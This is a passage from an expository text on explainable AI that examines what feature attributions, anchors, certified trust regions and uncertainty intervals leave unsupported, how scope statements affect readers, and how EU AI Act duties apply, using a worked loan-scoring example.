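Xuan and colleagues wrote shorter records that their chatbot, the Explanation Navigator, uses to answer questions about an explanation. Each record covers an explanation method as used with a particular model and dataset. It includes the explanation's purpose (what it communicates), mechanism (how the software produces it) and boundaries (what a reader can't conclude from it).

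According to the record for feature attributions, the chart applies only to the selected applicant and doesn't show which factors matter across applicants. It explains the current score but doesn't predict what would happen if the applicant's circumstances changed. According to the record for ICE curves, the main limit is that the chart can't rank the factors, because the software tests one factor at a time. Recording the cause of a limit is useful because anyone who knows it can work out other limits that the record doesn't mention.

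It is hard to decide which boundaries to include, because an explanation leaves endless conclusions unsupported. Xuan and colleagues included the unsupported conclusions that kept coming up in their interviews. This keeps the list short and relevant, but nine people looking at three charts are unlikely to have made every common mistake. A presenter who uses a different kind of chart would need to watch people read it.

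Simplifying a record can also introduce errors. SHAP starts from the average score, which can differ from the score of an average person, but according to the attribution record, the software works by "comparing your current details to an average applicant". In the one-input model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x and the output both average 0, someone with x = 0 gets an output of 1 and therefore an attribution of +1. A reader who relied on the record would have expected an attribution of 0, because that person's only input is exactly average.

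### A completed record

The following record for A's feature attribution combines entries from both templates. The last column shows what someone has to do to fill in each row.

| Entry | For A's attribution | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Divides the 15 points between A's score of 40 and the average of 55 into −7.5 for debt and −7.5 for the job | Read about the method |
| Mechanism | Reveals A's debt and job in both possible orders and averages the steps | Read about the method |
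| Comparison group | All applicants, with the four combinations of debt and job equally common | Examine the data |
| Breadth | A and others with high debt and no steady job, a quarter of applicants | Run the method on other applicants |
| Accuracy | Exact, with no sampling or approximation | Check the software's settings and add up the figures |
| Boundary: changes | Clearing the debt would add 20 points, not 7.5 | Run the model with d = 0 |
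| Boundary: other people | B's attribution to debt is −2.5, and clearing the debt would not change B's score | Run the method and the model for B |
| Boundary: the world | No evidence on whether A would repay a loan | Compare the model's output with real outcomes |
| Expiry | When the lender changes its model or the mix of applicants changes | Keep track of versions |

Knowing the method is enough for only two of the nine rows. The rest require access to the model, the data or the software. An outside adviser who sees only the chart could warn A that −7.5 may not be the effect of clearing the debt, but couldn't tell A that the effect is 20.

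The breadth row is easy to fill in here because the model has only two yes-or-no inputs. With dozens of inputs, hardly anyone matches A exactly, so it is more useful to work out how much someone can differ from A before the explanation fails.

### Rules with a measured scope

In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) present a form of explanation that includes the conditions under which it holds. They had developed LIME two years earlier and saw that its weights don't show which other sentences they apply to. For example, LIME might explain a positive prediction for "This movie is not bad" by giving "not" a positive weight. A reader may then expect "not" to be positive in the next review, but it isn't in "not good".

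An anchor is an if-then rule that is enough, almost always, to fix the model's output whatever the other inputs are. For the film review, the anchor is "if the sentence contains 'not' and 'bad', the model predicts positive". Two numbers describe its scope. Let x be the case to be explained, f the model, R the rule, and z a case drawn at random from some distribution D. Then

$$\text{precision}(R)=P\big(f(z)=f(x)\mid z\text{ satisfies }R\big)\qquad \text{coverage}(R)=P\big(z\text{ satisfies }R\big)$$

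Precision is how often the model gives the same output when the rule applies, and coverage is how often the rule applies. Ribeiro and colleagues look for the rule with the highest coverage among those whose precision reaches a chosen level, 95% in their examples.

For a large model, the number of possible rules is far too big to check them all, so the basic search builds a rule one condition at a time:

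1. Start with a rule that has no conditions and therefore applies to everyone.
2. Make a set of candidates, each of which adds one fact about the case.
3. Estimate each candidate's precision by generating cases that satisfy it and running the model on them.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest precision, and stop if it is high enough. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

Here is what the search finds for A's refusal in the debt-and-job model.

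| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 1/4 | 1 |
| High debt | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| No steady job | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| High debt and no steady job | 1 | 1/4 |

A quarter of all applicants are refused, so the empty rule has a precision of 1/4. Adding either condition raises precision to 1/2, and adding both raises it to 1. The anchor is "high debt and no steady job", which covers a quarter of applicants. A reader who concluded from A's case that high debt leads to refusal can see from the second row that this is right only half the time.

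Step 3 takes most of the computation, because each estimate requires many runs of the model. Ribeiro and colleagues use fewer runs by borrowing a method from the study of "multi-armed bandits", the problem of finding the best of several slot machines in as few plays as possible. In each round, the search takes one more sample for the candidate with the best results so far and one for the rival that could still turn out to be better. It stops once any remaining difference must be smaller than a set tolerance. The tolerance matters for A because "high debt" and "no steady job" are exactly tied, so no amount of sampling would separate them.

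Because the search relies on samples, it can only guarantee with high probability that the rule reaches the required precision. It also looks for short rules because they tend to have high coverage, without directly checking whether another rule covers more. The Alan Turing Institute notes that the method has to divide continuous inputs such as income into ranges, which can create arbitrary thresholds. It adds that the method may find no suitable rule if the required precision is too strict or the model too complex, and that it needs a lot of computation, especially with many inputs.

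A precise rule can still be uninformative. Three quarters of applicants in the debt-and-job model are approved, so the empty rule, which has no conditions, already has a precision of 3/4 for B's approval. If a lender approved 95% of applicants, the empty rule would pass the 95% test for any approval while explaining nothing. Ribeiro and colleagues trained their tabular models on balanced datasets, which avoids this problem, but a real lender's applicants may not be balanced. A presenter should therefore give the empty rule's precision alongside the anchor's.

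Anchors can be misread too. D has two equally good anchors, "no high debt" and "steady job", each with a precision of 1 and a coverage of 1/2. Showing just one hides the other, as it does with counterfactuals. A reader also can't tell from the rule for A that this model approves everyone who doesn't meet the rule's conditions. Precision measures how often the model makes the same prediction when an anchor's conditions hold, not how often that prediction is correct. One anchor in the paper links a credit score of 649 or below to the prediction "bad loan", and a precision of 95% would not mean that 95% of those borrowers default.

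### How the figures depend on the population

Precision and coverage are averages over a group of cases, so they can change when the group does, even if the model stays the same. Suppose half of applicants still have high debt, but 80% of that half now have steady jobs.

| Rule for A's refusal | Precision before | Precision after | Coverage before | Coverage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High debt | 1/2 | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
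| High debt and no steady job | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/10 |

The precision of "high debt" falls to 1/5 because only a fifth of high-debt applicants now lack a steady job. Nothing has changed for A or in the lender's formula. A figure the lender worked out on one year's applicants could be badly wrong the next year or at another branch.

The precision of the longer rule stays at 1 because the formula refuses everyone who meets both conditions. Readers can safely rely on this only when someone has proved it from the model. Even if 1,000 samples all agree with the rule, there may be exceptions too rare to have turned up, and these could be common in a different population.

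The figures also depend on how the software generates cases. For tables of data, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the values named in the rule and draw the rest of the row from real data. If the rest can come from anyone's row, the result may not describe real people who satisfy the rule. Suppose half of applicants have high debt, and 80% of them have steady jobs, compared with 20% of the other applicants. Half of all applicants then have steady jobs, so half of the artificial high-debt applicants would too, and the software would report a precision of 1/2 for "high debt". Among real high-debt applicants, the precision is 1/5. The choice between real and artificial combinations also affects Shapley values when inputs are correlated.

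The cases generated for text and images may not resemble any real population. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues replace words with similar ones that play the same grammatical role. For images, they paste part of one picture over another, and they acknowledge that the results are quite unrealistic. Coverage measures how often a rule applies to these artificial cases, so it would be a mistake to present it as the share of real photographs or reviews the rule applies to.

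Even so, such cases can reveal something about the model. One anchor for a system that answers questions about pictures was the single word "what". When a question about a picture of a dog began with "what", the system usually answered "dog", even when the question was about the floor. The explanation applied more widely than expected, which exposed a fault in the model.

### Certified regions around a case

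Anchors are a separate form of explanation, so they can't show how far an existing LIME explanation extends. In *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) start with an explanation of one case and look for the largest region around that case where the explanation still matches the model well enough. They only need to run the model on chosen inputs, without access to its inner workings.

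The region is a box centred on the case, and it extends the same distance w in both directions along every input. If g is the model, e the explanation, h a measure of how well the two agree (their "fidelity") and θ the lowest acceptable value, the aim is to find

$$\max\ w\quad\text{such that}\quad h\big(e(x),g(x)\big)\ge\theta\ \text{ for every } x \text{ in the box}$$

One example is the one-input model g(x) = 2 − (x − 1)². At x = 0, the output is 1 and rises at a rate of 2 per unit of x, so a local explanation for someone with x = 0 might be the straight line e(x) = 1 + 2x. The model expands to 1 + 2x − x², so the explanation is wrong by exactly x². If a presenter can accept an error of up to 0.25, the explanation holds from x = −0.5 to x = 0.5, and w is 0.5. At x = 2, which is outside this range, the line gives 5 and the model gives 1.

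The presenter would have to accept four times the error to double the width of the region. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between an explanation's simplicity, the size of the domain it covers and its accuracy. Here the explanation is always a straight line, so its simplicity is fixed and the presenter can only trade domain size against accuracy.

Nobody has the formula for a real model's error, so Dhurandhar and colleagues search by testing. In the example, the search might first try a box that reaches 1 in each direction and find a point where the error is too big. It would then halve the distance to 0.5 and find no such point. Next it would try 0.75, testing only the new part between 0.5 and 0.75, find a failure, and move back to 0.625. The search continues for a fixed number of steps and reports the largest box that passed.

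The simplest way to test a box is to pick points at random. A more elaborate way is to pick a few starting points, test around each, keep the half of them where the explanation did worst, and repeat, so that most runs go where a failure seems most likely. This works well if the explanation gets gradually worse closer to a failure. It is less likely to help if the model changes abruptly, for instance if a lender has a special rule for a narrow range of incomes.

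A box that passes may still contain failures that the tests missed, so the guarantee is a matter of probability. Let Q be the number of random points, and F the share of the tested region where the fidelity is within a small margin ε of its worst value. The probability of finding at least one such point is at least

$$1-e^{-QF}$$

The method will therefore wrongly approve a box with probability at most e^(−QF) if the explanation fails by more than the margin somewhere in it. This bound does not cover smaller failures. Suppose the method tests 100 random points in a box that reaches 0.51 in the example. The explanation fails in about 2% of this box, and the method would miss this about one time in seven. But the error there is at most about 0.26, just over the accepted 0.25, so the mistake hardly matters.

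Narrow, severe failures are more worrying. If the lender's special rule affects one ten-thousandth of the region, 1,000 random points will miss it about nine times out of ten. Reducing that chance to one in twenty would take about 30,000 points. F also has to be estimated, since nobody knows in advance how much of the region is bad. The search may test a dozen or more boxes, each with its own budget of Q runs, which could be expensive if the lender pays for each run or wants a region for every applicant. Dhurandhar and colleagues point out a possible saving in return, because one explanation can serve everyone inside its region.

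A certified region gives a stronger guarantee than an anchor, because the explanation has to hold at every point in the region and not just at 95% of them. But it is less informative about how many real applicants the explanation covers. The width of the box doesn't show how many are inside, and there may be none except the original one. If the mix of applicants changed, the region would stay the same, but the number inside it could rise or fall. A presenter who wants to write "this applies to 30% of applicants" has to count how many fall inside the region.

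Another limitation is the shape of the box, which extends equally far along every input. The units therefore matter, because a distance of 1 could be one pound of income or one year of employment. Even with sensible units, if a small change in one input makes the explanation fail, the box has to be narrow along every input.

The method also needs an explanation it can apply to other cases. LIME's weighted sum can produce a prediction for anyone. A's attributions of −7.5 and −7.5 can't, because they divide up one person's score and don't include a value for a steady job. Someone would have to turn them into a formula, and the certified region would depend on which formula they chose.

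Inside the region, readers can use the explanation to answer "what if" questions about the model to within the accepted error. Mittelstadt and colleagues thought approximations could be used this way once someone had established their domain. But a large region is not evidence that an explanation is suitable for other questions, such as whether clearing a debt would make someone more likely to repay.

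### Uncertainty intervals on attributions

An attribution from software is often an estimate, even when the chart shows a single exact number. The Shapley calculation for A had only two orders to average. A model with 20 inputs has more than two quintillion, so the software may have to average only a sample of them. LIME's attributions are also estimates, because each run draws new artificial cases. Sokol and Flach noted that nobody had worked out how many samples LIME needs for its explanations to be stable.

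An uncertainty interval shows how far the estimate might be from the result of a complete calculation. Suppose software estimated A's attribution to debt by picking orders at random. Each order gives either −5 or −10, so the average is −7.5 and each result differs from it by 2.5. With n orders, the standard error is 2.5/√n. After 100 orders, the 95% interval would be about −8.0 to −7.0. Making it ten times narrower, about −7.55 to −7.45, would take a hundred times as many orders, or 10,000.

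This calculation assumes that the software picks the orders independently and gets each step right, and the interval covers only sampling error. The 20-point effect of clearing A's debt is far outside that interval, and the −6.25 that A would get with a different mix of applicants is also outside it. With LIME, more samples make the weights more stable but can't make a straight line fit a curve. A narrow interval could therefore make a reader more confident in an unsupported conclusion, because "−7.5, give or take 0.05" looks like a precise answer to whatever the reader wanted to know.

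*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020) proposes BayesLIME, a Bayesian version of LIME that attaches a measure of uncertainty to each explanation. A Bayesian interval is a range that contains the true value with a stated probability, if its statistical assumptions are correct. Such intervals are mainly useful for deciding when to collect more samples. If the intervals for two inputs overlap heavily, the presenter shouldn't yet rank one above the other in the chart.

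### Whether these figures help readers

Ribeiro and colleagues claim that the scope of anchors is so clear that correct understanding is virtually guaranteed. In their user study, people predicted what a model would do in new cases more accurately and with less effort when they had anchors than when they had weighted sums or no explanation. The study measured how often people were right when they felt confident enough to predict, which is a good way to detect over-generalisation.

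But the study compared rules with weighted sums, and rules not only show their scope more clearly but also spare people the arithmetic. The study therefore supports using rules, but it can't show whether printing "precision 95%, coverage 25%" beside one makes any difference. Visible conditions also may not be enough. A decision tree is made up of such conditions, yet participants in the 200-person health experiment seldom noticed what a model's structure left open, whether it was a tree or an equation.

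*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* also tested its method on people. The researchers took 15 images of handwritten digits, hid the parts that LIME or BayesLIME had marked as most important, and asked 31 people to identify the digits. People were wrong 25.7% of the time when LIME had chosen the hidden parts and 30.7% of the time when BayesLIME had, which suggests that BayesLIME was somewhat better at finding the parts that mattered. The evidence is modest, and the paper's p-value of 0.028 is hard to reconcile with its standard errors of 0.003, which would make a gap of five percentage points far more significant. The experiment also didn't test whether people could interpret an uncertainty interval, since they only had to identify partly hidden digits.

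## Writing a statement of limits beside the explanation

Few loan applicants would read a nine-row record like the one for A's attribution. A presenter can instead write a scope statement, a few sentences beside the explanation about what readers can and can't conclude from it. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested a note of this kind, a warning not to mistake a prediction for a cause.

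### Why counterfactuals look like causes

People often judge causes by imagining alternatives. Tešić and Hahn describe a runner with a sprained ankle who takes a painkiller, gets tired and loses a race. People blame the painkiller more if they know of another painkiller that wouldn't have made the runner tired than if the other one has the same side effect.

A sentence like "If Tom had owned an office plant, the system would have predicted a higher salary" describes only the model's prediction, though it invites the same comparison. A model can predict well from inputs that don't cause the outcome. For example, renting a penthouse is a sign of a high salary because the salary pays the rent. A model can also leave out real causes, since many fitting methods shrink or drop inputs to keep the model simple.

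*How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for artificial intelligence decisions* reports four experiments in which 731 participants judged counterfactuals more helpful than causal explanations such as "because you asked for a high amount, your loan application was not approved". But counterfactuals didn't improve participants' predictions of the system's decisions any more than causal explanations did. A presenter therefore can't count on readers to complain when a counterfactual misleads them.

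### Counterfactuals as career advice

In Tešić and Hahn's first experiment, 93 adults in the UK and Ireland imagined that a friend wanted advice on how to raise his salary. They considered nine factors. Some, such as an advanced degree, plausibly affect pay. Others seem irrelevant, such as an office plant or a smart watch, and a few, such as expensive clothes or a penthouse, are more likely to result from high pay than to cause it. Tešić and Hahn devised the factors and the explanations without using a real model.

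They randomly divided the participants into three groups. A control group of 30 heard nothing about an AI system. Another 31 learned that an AI system used these factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. The remaining 32 also read a counterfactual for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

For each factor, participants rated from 0 to 100 to what extent they expected employees with that factor to earn more, how confident they were in that answer, and how strongly they would recommend the factor to Tom as a way to raise his salary. Some questions asked them to assume that Tom had the time and money, so that neither would affect their advice.

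People who read the counterfactuals recommended the factors more strongly than either of the other groups did. But they did not differ significantly from people who saw only the prediction in how well they thought the factors predicted salary. The table gives the p-values. A low p-value means chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference.

| Groups compared | Recommending the factor | Expecting it to go with higher pay |
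|---|---|---|
| Control and prediction only | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Prediction only and counterfactual | below 0.001 | 0.36 |
| Control and counterfactual | below 0.001 | 0.002 |

The counterfactuals therefore seem to have changed people's beliefs about what would raise a salary, not just their opinion of the factors as predictors. Recommendations about an advanced degree and the choice between the public and private sectors did not differ significantly between the groups. People already rated these two highly, and the scale stopped at 100.

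The effect was small. A participant's group accounted for about 3% of the variation in the ratings (η² = 0.03), and Tešić and Hahn describe the experiment as underpowered, with too few participants to detect an effect of this size reliably.

The effect may not be specific to counterfactuals either. Tešić and Hahn told the prediction-only group that they didn't know how important each factor was to the system. The counterfactual group learned that any one of the factors was enough to change the prediction. A bar chart with a long bar for "office plant" might have influenced that group just as much.

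### A note about correlation

The second experiment repeated the first with 271 people and added a note for half of them, which made six groups of about 45. The note for the counterfactual group made three points:

- AI systems learn correlations in data.
- A factor may be correlated with a higher salary without causing it.
- The explanations are about the correlations that the system has found, not about what actually causes a higher salary.

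The prediction-only group read the first two points, and the control group read a general reminder that correlation does not imply causation. Participants saw the note on its own page during the introduction. Tešić and Hahn reminded them of it before they answered the questions, but the paper doesn't specify how many times.

Without the note, counterfactuals again led to stronger recommendations. People who read counterfactuals with the note recommended the factors less strongly than people who read them without it (p = 0.01). Their recommendations did not differ significantly from those of people who saw only the prediction, with or without a note. The note had no other significant effect on any of the three ratings in any group.

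That is encouraging, but the note may not have undone all of the system's influence. Among people without a note, recommendations in the prediction-only group also differed significantly from those in the control group (p = 0.02), so the prediction alone may have affected people's advice. The counterfactual group could therefore match the prediction-only group and still be influenced by the prediction.

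Participants also answered soon after reading that the factors might not be causes, and finished in under nine minutes on average. A loan applicant might read a letter months before deciding what to do about a debt. Some participants may also have given lower ratings because they could guess what the researchers wanted.

The note was about causation, so the result doesn't show whether readers would heed a warning not to generalise from one case to everyone. Someone could accept that the office plant isn't a cause and still believe it would change the system's prediction for every employee. The experiment is evidence that notes can work, but it didn't test one like a lender's "this explanation applies only to you".

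### Which error to name

In Xuan and colleagues' health experiment, every explanation also came with a note, but most participants missed the limits. Those notes described the explanation's purpose, whereas Tešić and Hahn's named a specific mistake. That difference may be why theirs worked, but the experiments also measured different things. A direct test would give two groups the same explanation, one with a note describing its purpose and the other with a note warning about a specific mistake.

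The best errors to name are common ones that would lead readers to a bad decision. The interviews about Alex's credit score are a reasonable place to start looking for the errors readers make with the three kinds of local explanation.

| Explanation | Error to name | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Reading a factor's share of the score as the effect of changing it | "This is not the number of points you would gain by clearing your debt." |
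| Counterfactual explanation | Assuming that the change involves the most important factor | "This is one change that would have led to approval. It does not show which factor mattered most." |
| ICE curve | Assuming that everyone's curve looks the same | "This curve is for your application. Another applicant's may have a different shape." |

The choice also depends on what the reader will do with the explanation. A patient might try to change a measurement that the model uses only as a sign of disease, so a warning about causation could prevent harm. A loan applicant usually wants to know how the lender's model will respond.

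Tešić and Hahn's note could mislead applicant A. Tom's employer sets his salary, so changing the system's prediction would not raise his pay. But the lender's model sets A's score, and clearing the debt would raise it from 40 to 60. If A read that the model had found only correlations, A might conclude that clearing the debt wouldn't help. A better note would separate the two claims: "Clearing your debt would raise your score with us. The score does not show whether it would make you more likely to repay."

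### General or specific wording

A lender can write "results may differ for other applicants" once and print it under every explanation. The statement is almost always true, but it doesn't specify whose results would differ or by how much. To write a specific statement, such as "for you, clearing the debt would change nothing", someone has to run the model. The lender also has to check that statement again whenever the model changes.

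General wording may work when readers know the subject. Tešić and Hahn didn't tell participants in their note which of the nine factors raise a salary, but most people can judge for themselves whether an office plant does. They can't judge the effect of an obscure blood marker this way. Tešić and Hahn expect counterfactuals to affect causal beliefs at least as much in unfamiliar subjects, though they haven't tested this. If so, readers would most need help in unfamiliar subjects, where they are least able to apply a general note.

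Their note also used the word "correlation", which not every applicant will know. A plainer version would be "People who rent penthouses tend to earn more, but renting one won't raise your pay." This is a stronger claim, because it rules out an effect that they had only questioned. The writer should be sure there is no such effect before using it.

### Where and how often

Tešić and Hahn put the note before the explanations and then reminded people of it, so the experiment can't show which of the two mattered. A note that comes first may stop a false belief from forming, but readers don't yet have an explanation to apply it to, and they won't see it if someone forwards them only the chart.

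A sensible default is to put the statement beside the explanation, as close as possible to the words or number that readers are likely to misread. In a conversation, a chatbot can wait to state the limit until someone asks a question that the explanation can't answer.

Whether to repeat a note depends on the reader. An applicant who receives one letter may need a reminder months later, when deciding whether to pay off the debt, so the lender could repeat the note on the page for new applications. A loan officer who reads dozens of explanations a day has already seen the standard note many times, so another copy is unlikely to help.

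### Rewriting a sentence for applicant B

Suppose the lender approves B and writes, "Your high debt lowered your score by 2.5 points." The figure comes from B's attribution, but clearing the debt would leave B's score at 60. Each row in this table is an attempt to fix the sentence.

| Wording | What B could still wrongly conclude |
|---|---|
| "Your high debt lowered your score by 2.5 points." | Clearing the debt would add 2.5 points |
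| The same, followed by "This figure shows how much your debt contributed to your score." | Clearing the debt would add 2.5 points |
| The same, followed by "It does not show what would happen if you cleared the debt." | Clearing the debt would probably help, by some unknown amount |
| "Clearing your debt would leave your score at 60." | This lender doesn't care about debt |

The second version adds a description of purpose and changes nothing. The third warns B about the right error but leaves B's actual question unanswered. The fourth answers it by running the model with the debt cleared, and B no longer needs the −2.5. But it creates a new opportunity to over-generalise, because B's debt would matter a great deal if B lost the steady job. A fuller letter could read:

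> We approved your application with a score of 60. Clearing your debt would leave the score at 60. If you lost your steady job while your debt was still high, the score would fall to 40 and we would refuse a new application. These figures are for you, under the scoring system we use today. Debt can matter more to someone without a steady job.

The letter doesn't discuss whether clearing a debt makes people more likely to repay, because none of B's decisions depends on it. An analyst using the same results to design a debt-relief scheme would need that warning most.

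If the lender has to keep the attribution chart, it can put a caption beside the bar: "This is debt's share of the difference between your score and the average score. Clearing your debt would not change your score." The caption is shorter than the letter because it deals with only one misreading.

Being this specific has a drawback for the lender. B's letter discloses three of the four scores the formula can give to combinations of debt and job. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) warns that describing a system's limits can expose how it works, especially when someone combines several explanations. One letter would reveal much less about a model with dozens of inputs, but applicants could learn more by comparing their letters.

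### Warnings that readers ignore or take too far

Tešić and Hahn borrowed the idea of a note from research on tobacco warnings and on correcting misinformation. Their participants had good reason to read the note because they were in a paid study and it had a page to itself. Someone who opens a letter from a lender looks for the decision first and may never reach the caveats, so the effect could well be weaker outside an experiment.

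People can also stop responding to warnings they hear too often. Phillips and colleagues mention this "cry-wolf" effect in weather alerts and suggest that including a little more information may help. Their example of a good short warning is "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", which almost anyone can understand quickly. It includes the danger and the need to act, and leaves out only the reason for the warning. "Interpret with caution" is just as short but doesn't include the danger or the need to act.

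A lender could reduce repetition by showing a warning only to the applicants it concerns. In the debt-and-job model, a change in debt would affect the scores of A and C but not those of B and D, so only B and D need to read that changing their debt would make no difference. Software can check this by running the model once more for each applicant with their debt changed. A lender would have to test on its own letters whether readers pay more attention to a rarer warning.

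A warning may lead some readers to dismiss a sound explanation. Tešić and Hahn didn't measure trust, but they found that the note had no significant effect on how well people thought the factors predicted salary. This is some evidence that people didn't simply stop believing the system.

However, people who read counterfactuals gave lower recommendations with the note for almost all of the nine factors. This is an improvement for office plants but may not be for a degree, which can raise someone's salary. An average over all nine factors can't show whether readers became more discerning or just more cautious about everything. To judge a note fairly, a presenter has to count the correct conclusions it discourages as well as the wrong ones.

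### Official requirements

Official guidance and law deal mainly with the limits of AI systems and hardly at all with the limits of their explanations. Phillips and colleagues propose four non-binding principles for explainable AI in NIST IR 8312, a report written for and published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

One of the principles, "knowledge limits", requires a system to operate only under the conditions it was designed for and only when it is sufficiently confident in its output. For example, a program that identifies birds should not name a species if the picture shows an apple or a very blurry bird. A lender's system could follow this principle by declining to score an applicant whose employment status is missing. But B's application is complete and ordinary, so the system could follow the principle and still show B "debt: −2.5" without comment.

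Another principle, "explanation accuracy", requires an explanation to reflect correctly how the system produced its output. The explanation can leave out details, and B's attribution would satisfy the principle if one accepts −2.5 as a correct average. The principle most relevant to misreading is "meaningful", which a system fulfils only if the intended recipient understands the explanation.

Under the transparency rule in *Article 13* of the EU AI Act, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that deployers, the organisations that use them, can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists what the instructions for use should cover, including the system's purpose, accuracy and "limitations of performance". *Recital 72* in the Act's preamble, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also refers to the system's strengths and limitations.

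Article 13's duty to help deployers interpret the output arguably covers the limits of explanations. *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide to engineering practices for meeting the Act's requirements, treats explanation techniques as one way to satisfy the article. If a supplier provides attribution charts with its scoring software but never warns the lender that a bar doesn't show how the score would change if the input changed, the lender may well misinterpret the charts. But Article 13 doesn't explicitly require suppliers to state what an explanation leaves open, and the instructions go to the lender, not to A or B.

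Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* lets a person affected by certain decisions demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The deployer must have based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, with one category excepted. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

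After the refusal, A might be able to use this right if the Act classes the lender's system as high-risk. B's application succeeded, so B would have little to complain about. A lawyer could argue that an explanation most applicants misread is not clear, but Article 86 doesn't expressly require a scope statement.

In July 2026, the European Union postponed Article 13 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The article now applies to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026) lists employment, education and access to essential services among the uses Annex III covers. For high-risk systems that are products, or safety components of products, under the EU laws in Annex I, the article applies from 2 August 2028. If a system is on the market before the relevant date, the Act covers its operators only if the design changes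 significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86. Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives the amended timetable, under which provisions without their own date apply from 2 August 2026. By its wording, this includes Article 86. But the right in Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. It is unclear from the timetable whether anyone can use the right before then.

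### Who is responsible for a misreading

A notice may protect the presenter more than the reader. A lender that knows applicants misread its chart could use a notice as an excuse not to improve the chart. It could print "this is not advice on how to change your score" underneath and blame anyone who still gets it wrong. Applicants would then have to work out what the warning means in practice, even though only the lender can run the model with the debt cleared.

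Leaving out the statement of limits wouldn't help a loan applicant. An explanation has the same limits whether or not the lender mentions them, and readers can't allow for a limit they don't know about. In Tešić and Hahn's experiment, people who read such a statement were less likely to treat a counterfactual explanation as career advice.

This is a good argument against saying nothing, but it doesn't justify every notice. The objection is much stronger against the line under the chart, which leaves the applicant to find the answer, than against the letter to B, where the lender has already found it by running the model.

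NIST's "meaningful" principle also implies that the presenter is at fault when most applicants misread a notice. If an explanation is meaningful only when its intended recipient understands it, then printing the notice isn't enough.

EU law, by contrast, has relaxed its "AI literacy" requirement for staff who work with AI systems. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the AI Act used to require providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that these staff had a sufficient level of it. Since the Omnibus, they only have to support its development, without guaranteeing any individual's level. A lender could meet that duty even if some of its loan officers misread the charts they discuss with applicants.

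Whoever has access to the model should do the work that requires it, including finding out what a change would do and checking whether readers have understood the answer. The applicant still has to make the decisions that the lender can't, such as whether to pay off the debt or look for a steady job.

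## Adding background information and further explanations

A scope statement can stop a reader from drawing a wrong conclusion, but the reader may still not know the right one. A presenter can also supply some of what the explanation leaves out, such as how the model works or what it would predict for someone else. These additions take more space than a one-line warning, and readers can misread them too.

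### Context for a car-insurance price

Bove, Aigrain and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations*, designed a web page that explains a car-insurance quote to people who know little about insurance or machine learning. The basic explanation is a feature attribution from SHAP. Each input has its own card, with the customer's value and how much it raises or lowers the price. They added three kinds of context:

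- **The model.** A text above the cards describes how the model estimates the price, which of the customer's details it uses and how to read the cards. Bove and colleagues included this guidance because people can mistake a local explanation for a global one if nobody tells them that an effect holds for this prediction only.
- **The subject.** Each card has a short note from an actuary on how that input can affect insurance prices in general.
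- **Outside factors.** An extra card in a different colour covers gender. The company asks for it so that it can address customers correctly, but the model doesn't use it.

A separate set of features lets customers explore the explanation. They can sort the cards to show the biggest effects first or the inputs they could change first, or group the cards by topic. They can also open a page for each input that shows the price for other values. In one example, the customer's price was €187.22, and with other car models it would have ranged from €143.91 to €236.81.

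The page is an ICE curve in another format, so the other inputs stay fixed. In reality, a different car would also have a different engine and market value. The page includes a warning that the prices are only illustrations.

Bove and colleagues wanted these examples to correct two beliefs: that a car model has the same effect on everyone's price, and that any car model would have the same effect on this customer's price. The examples contradict only the second, because every price is for the same customer. The people in the credit interviews all generalised from curves of this kind.

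The first belief is wrong for this model, which multiplies the expected number of claims by the expected cost of a claim. The effect of a car in euros therefore generally depends on who drives it. To show that an effect differs between people, a presenter needs to compare at least two people. In the debt-and-job model, the presenter could put B's flat curve for debt beside A's falling one.

The notes about the subject might even encourage readers to over-generalise. For example, "High debt can make it harder to keep up with repayments" is a reasonable general remark, but next to B's "debt: −2.5", it would make B more likely to think that clearing the debt would raise the score.

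### What the additions changed

Bove and colleagues tested the page in a supervised lab with 80 people aged 18 to 35 who had little knowledge of AI or insurance. Each participant used one of four versions. They had to advise Marianne, an imaginary customer who wanted to insure a car she shares with her 21-year-old daughter. With the page open in front of them, they answered "true", "false" or "I don't know" to 22 statements, then rated their satisfaction.

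| Version | Correct answers out of 22 | Satisfaction, from 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Cards only | 14.37 | 3.65 |
| Cards and context | 15.90 | 4.57 |
| Cards and exploration | 14.32 | 4.27 |
| Cards, context and exploration | 15.05 | 4.79 |

People who saw the two versions with context gave an average of 1.15 more correct answers than those who saw the two without, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Exploration had no significant effect on understanding, and people who had it scored slightly lower than those who didn't. Both additions made people significantly more satisfied, by 0.72 points for context (p = 0.0003) and 0.42 for exploration (p = 0.03). Neither worked significantly better when combined with the other.

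The result for understanding is inconclusive. Going by the published averages and test results, the true gain from context could be between about zero and 2.4 answers. If the real gain were 1.15, an experiment of this size would find a significant effect only about half the time. Finding one 80% of the time would take about 170 people. The experiment also tested the three kinds of context together, so it can't show which helped.

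The gain in satisfaction is clearer but harder to interpret. Bove and colleagues suggest that people expect insurers to be secretive and may have welcomed any openness. They also note that in an earlier experiment by Cheng and colleagues (2019), interaction instead improved understanding but not satisfaction. A company that measured only satisfaction would have counted the exploration features as a success without evidence that anyone understood the price better.

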